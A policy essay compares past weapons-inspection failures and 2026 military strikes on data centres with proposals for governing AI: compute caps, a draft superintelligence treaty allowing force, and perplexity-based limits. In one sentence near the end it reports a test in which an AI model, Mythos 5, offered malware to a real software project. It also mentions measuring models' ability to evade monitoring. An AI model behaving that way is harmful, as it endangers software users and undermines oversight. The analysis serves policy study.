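Governments have sometimes acted on indicators like these before anyone could inspect the site. In four well-documented cases between 1993 and 2003, the United States suspected weapons work that inspectors could not find or that nobody could later confirm. In two others, both in Iraq, inspectors and intelligence agencies missed real weapons programmes. People remember these cases because governments got them wrong, so nobody can use them to calculate how often such judgements fail. But official inquiries and inspectors have examined most of them in enough detail to explain the mistakes.

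### The Yinhe and Kumchang-ri

In the summer of 1993, the United States alleged that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for poison gas to Iran. *Saudis May Inspect Chinese Cargo Due in Iran* (Los Angeles Times, 1993) identifies the suspected chemicals as thiodiglycol, a mustard-gas ingredient, and thionyl chloride, which can be used to make nerve gas or pesticides. According to ADST (2018), an archive of interviews with American diplomats, the supposedly "solid gold" intelligence went straight to the president.

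The United States pressed Gulf states to keep the ship out of their ports, so it waited at sea for more than three weeks while American warships and aircraft followed it. China angrily denied the accusation. The governments agreed that Saudi officials would lead an inspection in the port of Dammam, with American experts present. The State Department then admitted that a search of the ship's 600 containers had found no evidence of the chemicals (Los Angeles Times, *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*). The suspect container held "toys, ballpoint pens, and a lot of anodyne stuff".

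China demanded an apology, but the State Department only called the incident "unfortunate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. Some American officials suggested the crew had thrown the chemicals overboard. Directors of the Chinese shipping line, which claimed $12.93 million in damages, told the South China Morning Post that this was "absolutely impossible". The crew would certainly have found it hard to do unseen with the US Navy nearby. The general suspicion of Chinese exports was more reasonable than the accusation against this ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Banned Chemicals Found on Ship With Cargo From China* describes the discovery of banned chemicals on another ship some months later, in a shipment that may have been bound for Iraq.

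The accusation was easy to test because it concerned one ship and two substances. If the inspectors had found thiodiglycol, they would have had to ask whether the buyer wanted it to make mustard gas or to dye cloth.

Suspicion of Kumchang-ri, a mountain site in North Korea, developed more slowly. Satellite photographs had shown pipelines and tunnels there in 1989. According to *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, a profile by the American non-proliferation group NTI, suspicion grew when analysts learned that the military crew that had built the Yongbyon nuclear complex was also working at the site. Some judged from the excavated soil that the caverns could hold a reactor or a plutonium extraction plant, and thought the dams and pipes would cool it. North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production, so a hidden reactor would have been a serious violation.

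In August 1998 the New York Times reported these suspicions. Nautilus Institute's *NORTH KOREA’S UNDERGROUND CONSTRUCTION* criticizes other media for repeating the story and largely ignoring the Pentagon's denial that it was accurate. North Korea said it used the site to store food and asked for $300 million to let Americans in. It settled for food aid, and after the visit it received 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million.

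The American team of 14, including technical experts, visited the site from 20 to 22 May 1999, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). Almost all of the tunnels were still bare rock. The team judged the underground area unsuitable for a plutonium reactor, according to a summary of its findings by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The U.S. Department of State's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) confirms that a second team found the site empty and unfinished a year later.

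The inspectors only had to establish whether a reactor would fit in the tunnels, which depends on the tunnels' size and shape, and not what the tunnels were for. But their visits could not rule out nuclear work elsewhere in the country. Around that time, North Korea was acquiring uranium enrichment equipment from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

### The Al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant

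On 7 August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa plant in Khartoum, Sudan, and killed a night watchman.

The most important evidence was a soil sample that a CIA agent had collected near the plant months earlier. A laboratory found that it contained EMPTA, a chemical known mainly as an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. The CIA also believed that Osama bin Laden, who had lived in Sudan until 1996, was seeking chemical weapons and had financial links to the plant. American officials concluded that Al-Shifa was making or handling EMPTA for him.

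Some of what US officials told the public about the Al-Shifa plant was wrong. They described it as heavily guarded and said they knew of no medicines made there. It was one of Sudan's main producers of medicines, and the United Nations had approved a contract for it to send veterinary drugs to Iraq. Foreign engineers and diplomats had been inside. The US government did not know that a Saudi businessman, Salah Idris, had bought the plant five months before the strike. The New York Times reported in 1999 that a CIA analysis had recommended collecting more soil before the strike, and that State Department analysts had doubted the link to bin Laden.

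Idris's lawyers hired Thomas Tullius, a chemist at Boston University, who found no EMPTA in samples from the ruins. The United States froze Idris's bank accounts, then released the money in 1999 after he sued, but did not admit a mistake. It also opposed Sudan's request for a United Nations investigation.

Senior American officials have never accepted that they were wrong. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 reported in 2004 that President Clinton, the CIA director George Tenet and others still defended their judgement, citing the soil sample, but that no independent evidence had emerged to support that judgement. Defenders can say that EMPTA has hardly any known commercial use, that fire and time might have destroyed traces, and that the plant could have made medicines as well as a weapons ingredient. Critics reply that one sample from outside a building, with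 no second sample to check it, cannot establish what happened inside. The critics have the better case about the plant, because nobody has found anything there that a medicine factory would not have. But they cannot explain the soil sample with certainty, and the destruction of the building made it much harder to explain.

### Two Iraqi programmes that inspectors missed

During the 1980s, inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year to check its declared nuclear fuel, and it was all there. They had no right to inspect the rest of the site, where Iraqi scientists were developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb.

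Iraq's most advanced method of enriching uranium used magnets. A magnetic field bends the path of a light uranium atom slightly more than that of a heavy one, so a machine can collect them separately. The United States had used this method for its first bomb and then dropped it as wasteful, and foreign analysts did not expect anyone to revive it. American planners began the bombing with two nuclear sites on their list, according to the US Air Force's history of the 1991 Gulf War, and inspectors later found more than 20.

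Iraq had to let the inspectors in after its defeat. In June 1991 a team acting on intelligence about hidden equipment photographed lorries carrying parts of the magnet system away from a military base, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq declared the enrichment work the next month.

Iraq concealed the purpose of Al Hakam, a plant in the desert south-west of Baghdad, for longer. It told the UN inspectors that the plant made animal feed from microbes, and later that it also made a biological pesticide. Both products require fermenters. Inspectors noticed that the plant was remote and well protected, with widely spaced buildings, but these features were only indicators of weapons work.

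The inspectors made progress by checking purchases. Foreign suppliers' records showed that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients that bacteria feed on. Iraq said it was for diagnosing diseases in hospitals, but its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. The imports would have lasted them nearly two centuries, and the medium spoils within a few years. It had also arrived in large drums, while hospitals need small packs, and about 17 tonnes of it were missing.

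On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, including anthrax and botulinum toxin, at Al Hakam. It kept denying that it had put them into weapons until August, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. UN inspectors supervised the plant's demolition in 1996.

### Aluminium tubes and trailers

The failure to find these programmes made American analysts more suspicious of Iraq a decade later. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy up to 60,000 tubes of high-strength aluminium, and Jordanian authorities intercepted a shipment. CIA analysts believed Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed.

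Centrifuge engineers at the US Department of Energy disagreed with the CIA that the tubes were meant for centrifuges. The tube walls were much thicker than those of rotors in working centrifuges, and the dimensions matched those of an 81 mm artillery rocket that Iraq already made. In September 2002, the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, told television viewers that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". In an intelligence estimate the following month, most American agencies sided with the CIA, but the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented.

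IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, interviewed engineers and examined the rocket programme. On 7 March 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, also concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets.

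The trailers were part of a separate accusation. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball had sought asylum in Germany and told German officials that Iraq made germ weapons in mobile laboratories. The Robb–Silberman commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to examine the intelligence failures, found in 2005 that almost everything American agencies believed about these laboratories came from him. The agencies had received nearly 100 reports of his claims, but only one American official had met him before the war.

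After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, soldiers found two trailers fitted with tanks and pipes. A CIA paper of 28 May 2003 called them the strongest evidence so far of a hidden biological weapons programme and described hydrogen production as a possible cover story. Technical experts sent by the Pentagon to examine the trailers had already reported that they were not for making biological weapons. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen for the balloons that artillery crews use to measure the wind. Curveball, the informant who had described mobile weapons laboratories, admitted in 2011 that he had invented his story.

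### Why the judgements failed

A second source might have prevented two of these mistakes. Another soil sample from Al-Shifa would have cost little, and an early American interview might have exposed Curveball. Sources were less of a problem with the tubes. The agencies had the tubes themselves and advice from people who built centrifuges, but they gave too little weight to the ordinary explanation. Looking for an innocent explanation isn't always enough, because it may be false. The inspectors at Al Hakam had one from the start, and they disproved it by calculating how much growth medium a hospital uses.

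Iraq's secrecy also led analysts to underestimate its weapons programmes before 1991 and to overestimate them later. In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons and kept poor records, so it could not later prove that they were gone. The Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein also wanted Iran to believe that he might still have such weapons. Foreign analysts were right that the government was hiding something, but it was partly hiding how weak it had become.

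Political pressure is harder to measure. Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, told the 11 September commission that he had considered what would happen if the United States spared Al-Shifa and terrorists then released nerve gas in the New York subway. That risk is a serious reason to act on weak evidence, but the same reasoning would justify bombing almost any suspected plant. On Iraq, the Robb–Silberman commission found no case in which officials had made analysts change their conclusions, though it accepted that the atmosphere had discouraged doubt. It had no mandate to examine how politicians had used the intelligence, so it could not settle the larger argument about pressure.

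| Case | What settled it | How long this took | Use of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yinhe | Saudi-led inspection | About a month | None |
| Kumchang-ri | American visits | Nine months from the press reports | None |
| Al-Shifa | Nothing that both sides accept | Still in dispute | Before any inspection |
| Tubes and trailers | Inspections, then a search of the whole country | Three years for the tubes | While inspectors were still working |
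| Iraq's nuclear work | Inspections with wide powers | Months | Iraq had already lost a war |
| Al Hakam | Suppliers' records and a confession | Nearly four years | Iraq had already lost a war |

On-site access quickly refuted the accusations against the ship and the tunnels because each was specific and concerned something too large to hide. Access was much less useful for exposing a false explanation for real equipment, and inspectors at Tuwaitha gave false reassurance because they could visit only declared material. Access also cannot help a government that has stopped listening to inspectors, as happened with the tubes.

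Inspections may be worthwhile even when they find nothing, because they can bring two benefits that bombing a site does not. In a U.S. Department of State briefing on Kumchang-ri, spokesman James Rubin argued that the visit provided information and that the promise of further visits had "deterrent value".

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Armies attacked commercial data centres in 2026, often without publishing evidence of what the computers were doing. But no government is known to have attacked a data centre because it suspected a forbidden AI project.

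On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) describes the strikes as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting such sites. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, debris from a nearby strike apparently damaged a third data centre, in Bahrain. Banking, payment and delivery services failed.

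Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guards attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the American armed forces do use Amazon's cloud, including to run Claude. No public information shows that they used these buildings. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a Just Security legal analysis, points out that American rules normally keep military data in the United States or on military premises. RUSI's researchers think it very unlikely that Iran knew.

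Going by its stated reason, Iran struck first and investigated afterwards, as the United States did at Al-Shifa. The laws of war require an attacker to establish before striking that a site makes an effective contribution to military action and that damaging it would bring a definite military advantage. If there is doubt, the attacker must generally treat the site as civilian.

Iran later gave other reasons. In April, the Revolutionary Guards claimed attacks on an Oracle data centre in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain, and spoke of "disabling the terror machine" after the killing of Iranians, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). In July, they claimed another attack in Bahrain as retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power station. Amazon had not confirmed the July attack when W.Media published *Iran targets Amazon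 Web Services data center in Bahrain*.

Iran's own data centres were targets too. The Jerusalem Post reported that a strike on 11 March hit a data centre in Tehran belonging to Bank Sepah, which pays much of Iran's military. SMEX, a digital rights group in Lebanon, cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in the city.

The war in Ukraine followed a similar course. On 17 September Russia's defence ministry said its forces had hit the largest data centre serving the Ukrainian military (Xinhua, *Russia strikes Ukraine's largest military data center*, 2026). Further strikes began on 23 September and within about two weeks had damaged or destroyed data centres of at least eight companies. The ministry said these sites processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. At least two of them were in Kyiv office buildings, and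 the shutdown of one interrupted several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026).

On 8 October Ukrainian drones set fire to a data centre of Yandex, the Russian search company, in the town of Sasovo and stopped its operations. The centre houses two supercomputers that train neural networks, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). It also stands on the grounds of a machine-tool factory that serves the defence industry, and at first it was unclear whether Ukraine had meant to hit the data centre or the factory. Drones damaged Yandex sites in the Kaluga region and in Vladimir over the next three days, which makes the factory a less likely target. By 23 October Ukraine had also hit a data centre of the bank Sber and a server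 farm of the social network VKontakte, according to Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026).

Despite that headline, Ukraine's stated reason for the strikes was retaliation, not AI. President Volodymyr Zelensky told reporters, "We always respond in kind", and referred to Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres (Hyatt, 2026, *'We always respond in kind'*). *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) places the strikes within a wider campaign against the infrastructure of large Russian businesses. Retaliation doesn't require knowing what a particular computer does, so better evidence about Yandex's work might not have changed Ukraine's decision.

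### What a suspicious government could learn about a data centre

The law may give little protection to the three-customer data centre described at the beginning. Just Security sets out two views on buildings that serve both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel hold that military use can make the whole building a target, and that an attacker need not count the civilian servers inside as separate losses. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count them. Under the first view, the few chips that the ministry rents could expose the software company's 20,000 chips to lawful attack.

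An attacker would also struggle to find out whether the ministry was there. RUSI's researchers explain that cloud companies do not publish client lists and that work can move between sites almost without interruption. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Yandex moved some of its customers' work to other facilities after the Sasovo strike. The Yinhe's containers, by contrast, stayed on the ship while diplomats argued. To get a comparable guarantee in a data centre, inspectors would have to control its network connections before negotiating access.

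It is harder to tell from outside what a data centre is for than what a chemical plant is for. The soil sample at Al-Shifa, though disputed, was evidence about a particular substance, whereas a data centre gives off heat whatever it computes. Inspectors could still check accusations about scale, using the approach they took at Kumchang-ri. Suppose a government accuses a rival of carrying out a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. This would take about 32,000 chips like those in the earlier example and 40 to 55 megawatts. If inspectors find that the site has a 5-megawatt supply, it could power at most about 4,000 such chips, which would need two years to finish the run. They could then dismiss the accusation without reading any code, but only for that site, and only if the rival had not spread the work over several others.

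The ease of deleting data helps dishonest operators, but it also harms honest ones. After the Yinhe inspection, some American officials could still imagine that the cargo had been thrown overboard. A laboratory with nothing to hide would face the same suspicion after an inspection, and with better reason, because wiping a drive is easier than dumping containers in front of a navy. If it had routinely deleted old logs to save space, then like Iraq after 1991, it would be unable to prove that something no longer existed. Al Hakam suggests a partial remedy, because the records that exposed it belonged to foreign suppliers and Iraq could not destroy them. Chip sellers, electricity companies and cloud providers hold similar records about AI developers, which can be used to clear or incriminate them.

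A wrong accusation could realistically lead to an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states could deter one another from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with strikes on data centres. Such a threat deters only if a state that holds back can expect not to be attacked. If rivals cannot tell a forbidden project from a commercial one, a state might be attacked either way and would have less reason to hold back. Any treaty clause that authorised force would have the same weakness. The events of 2026 also suggest that governments no longer regard commercial data centres as off limits.

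Time may be the greatest difficulty. The United States could wait nine months to see the tunnels at Kumchang-ri because a reactor takes years to build. A government that fears what a rival's 90-day training run will produce cannot wait that long, and it may be tempted to strike before the outcome is known. Negotiators would therefore have to agree, before any accusation arose, on who inspects, which machines inspectors may see and how many days the host may delay them. The Chemical Weapons Convention settled such terms in advance for its challenge inspections.

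## Rules that apply whatever the purpose

Governments can avoid judging a project's purpose if they agree on rules that apply whatever the purpose is. A purpose-blind threshold forbids every project above a certain size, so inspectors have to measure the project's size but don't have to determine its motive. Governments that agree to such a rule accept that it will stop some harmless projects.

Miotti (2023), then at the London AI company Conjecture, drafted such a rule in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The treaty's members would prohibit the "civilian or military" development, possession and use of any AI system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and regulate systems above 10^21. Miotti describes these figures as imperfect proxies for danger and would have members review them at least once a year. Because the ban covers possession, it would apply to anyone who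 had downloaded the Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, which was trained with about six times the permitted computation.

### The draft treaty on superintelligence

A longer draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency and regulate AI training by size. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence would kill everyone.

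| Computation in one run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report beforehand, with all training code and supervised access to the data |
| Over 10^23 FLOP, if the run adapts an existing model | Banned |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned |

The drafters say their numbers are guesses. The 20,000 chips in the data centre described at the beginning would reach the cap in a day and a half. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk only at ten times the cap, and the abandoned American control on model weights started at a hundred times the cap.

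The draft would also require members, within 120 days, to move every group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to sites that they declare to the agency. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, six months for 10^23 and five years for 10^24. Anyone who wanted to break the cap quickly would therefore need a cluster that the agency should already be monitoring.

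Better algorithms would gradually weaken the cap. According to the Chinese technology report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less. If the computation needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, the rate Epoch AI estimated in 2024, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in about four and a half years.

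Under the draft, the agency's director-general could lower the thresholds immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. By comparison, adding Novichok agents to the chemical schedules took twenty months. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, training across scattered or consumer hardware, alternatives to machine learning, and better AI chips.

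The treaty bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that capability, so Article II requires members to assume that any project exceeding the training limits without the agency's authorisation aims at superintelligence. The article has no provision for proving otherwise.

### A cancer model and a nerve-agent model

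Suppose a group of hospitals plans to train a model to predict which cancer treatments will work for which patients. The model would have 30 billion weights and train on 10 trillion tokens of medical records, scans and genetic data. That takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice the cap. The run would be illegal and would legally count as an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the model could not hold a conversation.

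The hospitals could halve the data, which would bring the run down to 9 × 10^23 FLOP but make the model less accurate. They would then have to report the run and wait up to 30 days for the agency to respond, or longer if it extended its review.

The hospitals could instead seek an exemption. The draft allows exemptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology if the director-general considers them safe and two thirds of the council agree. Officials would then have to decide whether the cancer model was really medical, which is again a judgment about purpose. This would be easier than judging a secret project, because the hospitals would have to make their case and open their code and data, whereas inspectors have to find a secret project first. But the council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and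 any six could block an exemption for reasons unrelated to safety.

Fine-tuning an open model with 70 billion weights on a billion tokens about making nerve agents takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, as calculated earlier. This is about one twenty-fourth of the reporting threshold. Eight chips can do it, which is half the number an owner may keep undeclared.

The drafters could fairly reply that they set out to prevent human extinction by superintelligence, not every misuse of AI, and that the CWC already forbids making nerve agents. A government also worried about misuse would need other rules alongside the cap, and those rules would probably depend on purpose.

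The limits also apply to each run separately, and Article IV has no rule for adding runs together. A developer could perform nearly 10^24 FLOP across a hundred runs without reporting any of them. This would take almost five years on 16 chips, and inspectors at a declared site would probably notice it. A final text should still close this gap.

### What the cap would cost

The rules would harm commercial AI even where nobody was training models. Inspectors would continuously check how declared chips were used, and owners would have to switch off any chips for which the inspectors' methods could not give enough assurance. Most of the proposed methods are unfinished, so many data centres that only answer users' questions might have to close temporarily unless on-site inspectors could make up for the missing methods.

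Research would become riskier for the people who do it. The restricted category includes anything that makes AI more efficient to use, so it could cover a method that only reduces a chatbot's electricity use. The agency would class restricted research as controlled or banned, and members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. To check compliance, the agency might track the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to work in the field. In the United States, a ban on publishing would face the same constitutional objections as a licence for weights. The drafters mention a 1979 case in which the American government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

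Whether the cap is justified depends mostly on how likely one thinks the next large training run, or one soon after it, is to produce something nobody can control. A delayed cancer model is a small loss if that danger is real and close, but if it is remote, the cap would cripple a large industry and much useful science for little benefit.

### Force as a last resort

Article XII allows any member to take "Protective Actions" against a state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, if there is credible evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence in breach of the limits. These include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and the council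 reviews the attack afterwards.

The drafters include the use of force because one country outside the treaty could defeat its purpose. They consider a superintelligence built by a single non-member as dangerous as a large nuclear war. A fixed cap makes the threat of force more predictable than a general warning against dangerous projects would, since a state that keeps its training runs under the cap knows it is complying.

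Other states may not know this, however. The draft provides for inspections of suspected sites within 24 hours, which is faster than under the CWC. But a majority of the council must first approve each inspection, whereas under the CWC an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it.

The presumption about purpose is much more serious when combined with the right to use force. If the hospitals were in a country that had not joined, another state could attack, citing their cancer model as an attempt to build superintelligence. The attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether it was. Article XII also covers anyone who "imminently intends" to break the limits, so governments would again have to guess at intentions, and a wrong guess could start a war. Members promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but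 non-members have made no such promise. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and many governments would deny that a training run is an armed attack.

### Four alternatives

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) are optimistic that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. That is most plausible for chips and computation, but the main alternatives to a cap would require outsiders to observe other things.

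| Approach | What somebody must observe | What it forbids needlessly | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration without a ban | Whether reports are true and complete | Nothing | Dangerous work that is declared honestly, or hidden well |
| Limits on measured capability | Test results from inside the laboratory | Highly capable models with safe uses | Abilities outside the test, and harmful adaptation |
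| Rules on conduct | The harmful act and who committed it | Very little | Preparation for the act |
| Making uses easier to tell apart | Which sites, models and weapons are military | Shared facilities and some dual-purpose systems | Dangerous civilian projects, and secret transfers |

Declarations are the easiest of these to introduce, and some companies already publish information voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the American advocacy group ARI, would require quarterly reports on the automation of AI research and a further report within four business days of any important change.

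Auditors could compare either kind of report, ARI's or Anthropic's, with chip counts and electricity bills. But ARI's reports would go confidentially to the American government, so they would not reassure China, and Anthropic chose its own measurements. Hospitals would only have to fill in a form, but a person adapting a model to make nerve agents would not report it.

### Limits on what a model can do

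The most detailed recent debate concerns limits on capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed to measure general ability by how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and researchers record the probability p of the token that actually follows:

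loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A lower loss means better predictions. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news article, puts the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37 per cent for the right token. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50 per cent. Developers would agree not to cross a common limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

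On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea of limiting how far AI can surpass human intelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want laboratories to show they have enough safeguards before passing each limit, and would loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. They did not propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty.

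Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and welcomed shared measures, but objected that loss reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), gives Kaplan's example. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's scale of overall capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to GPT-4o, which had about the same loss as o3 but scored only 127.

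Kaplan also warned that a laboratory could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as useful. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a humorous example, a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Finally, Kaplan worried that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce misbehaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

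Comparing laboratories is difficult too, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,200, but one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500. Their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. The LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would stop Anthropic sooner. Measuring loss per character would fix this. Finding a shared test is harder. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal source code, so no competitor or foreign inspector can repeat the measurement. If the laboratories published a common test text, somebody could train on it.

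One advantage of limiting loss rather than FLOP is that the limit does not weaken when algorithms improve. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, METR argues that loss is a better basis for slowing development than computation alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computation more efficiently. However, one commenter replying to Davidmanheim prefers caps on computation, because a limit on finished models lets laboratories keep accumulating better methods, which they could use as soon as the limit was lifted. The two measures would work better together, and Larsen and colleagues see perplexity limits as one possible part of a wider set of rules.

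The cancer model would probably pass a capability limit based on source code, because it would be bad at predicting programs. In that respect, the limit is better than the cap. The nerve-agent model would pass as well, because the limit applies to the base model, before fine-tuning. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. None of these measures how well a model designs poisons, so governments would need a separate test for that, and would have to apply it to everyone who adapted an open model.

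### Waiting for a harmful act

A rule on conduct would not restrict the cancer model but would punish anyone who used the nerve agent. Vaynman and Volpe recommend this approach for military AI. In domestic policy, supporters argue that regulating uses leaves developers free to experiment (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Carnegie Endowment adds that such rules can burden companies as much as rules on models do, and often more.

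A harm-based rule still needs a definition of harm. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses an incident that would not have to be reported under one reading of the Act, because it caused no physical damage. The European Commission's guidelines fill part of this gap by also counting serious cybersecurity breaches. A rule that required damage would not have covered the British test in which Mythos 5 offered malware to a real software project, because AISI found no resulting harm.

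Even a well-drafted rule on conduct takes effect only after the harm, which is too late for a system that nobody can stop.

### Lessons from a missile treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Inspectors counted missiles, read serial numbers and watched crews destroy them. The treaty ended in 2019. Hickey argues the treaty was possible because both governments considered these missiles destabilising and were confident they could recognise them.

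Hickey draws four lessons for AI: states should agree on red lines, share information, use satellites and other national means of verification, and limit the weapons that carry AI. A red line might forbid models that can copy themselves. States could also keep military models specialised, so that they are clearly different from the general models used in business. That may have looked easier when Hickey wrote in 2024, before the American armed forces built commercial models into their targeting system.

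Hickey proposes sharing information through a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after an agreement that let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. States would test one another's models, starting with allies and less sensitive subjects. Tests of public models reveal few secrets. Military models would be harder to test this way, because a government whose model could find an enemy's mobile nuclear launchers would want to hide that ability from the enemy. AI could also help with verification by searching satellite images and other data for patterns that human analysts miss.

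These measures would help rivals identify military models, but the cancer model and a civilian attempt at superintelligence might still look equally harmless. Limits on weapons are easier to check, though they would not affect a model that attacks computer networks.

Separate military facilities would serve the same aim as Hickey's four lessons, though they are not among them. If the ministry in the three-customer data centre moved its chips to its own building, inspectors could visit the software company without coming near state secrets. An enemy would also have a weaker legal case for bombing the commercial site. But the ministry would pay more for its computing, and governments would still have to decide what to do about the new building, which would presumably be closed to foreigners. Someone could also carry a commercial model into it on a portable drive.
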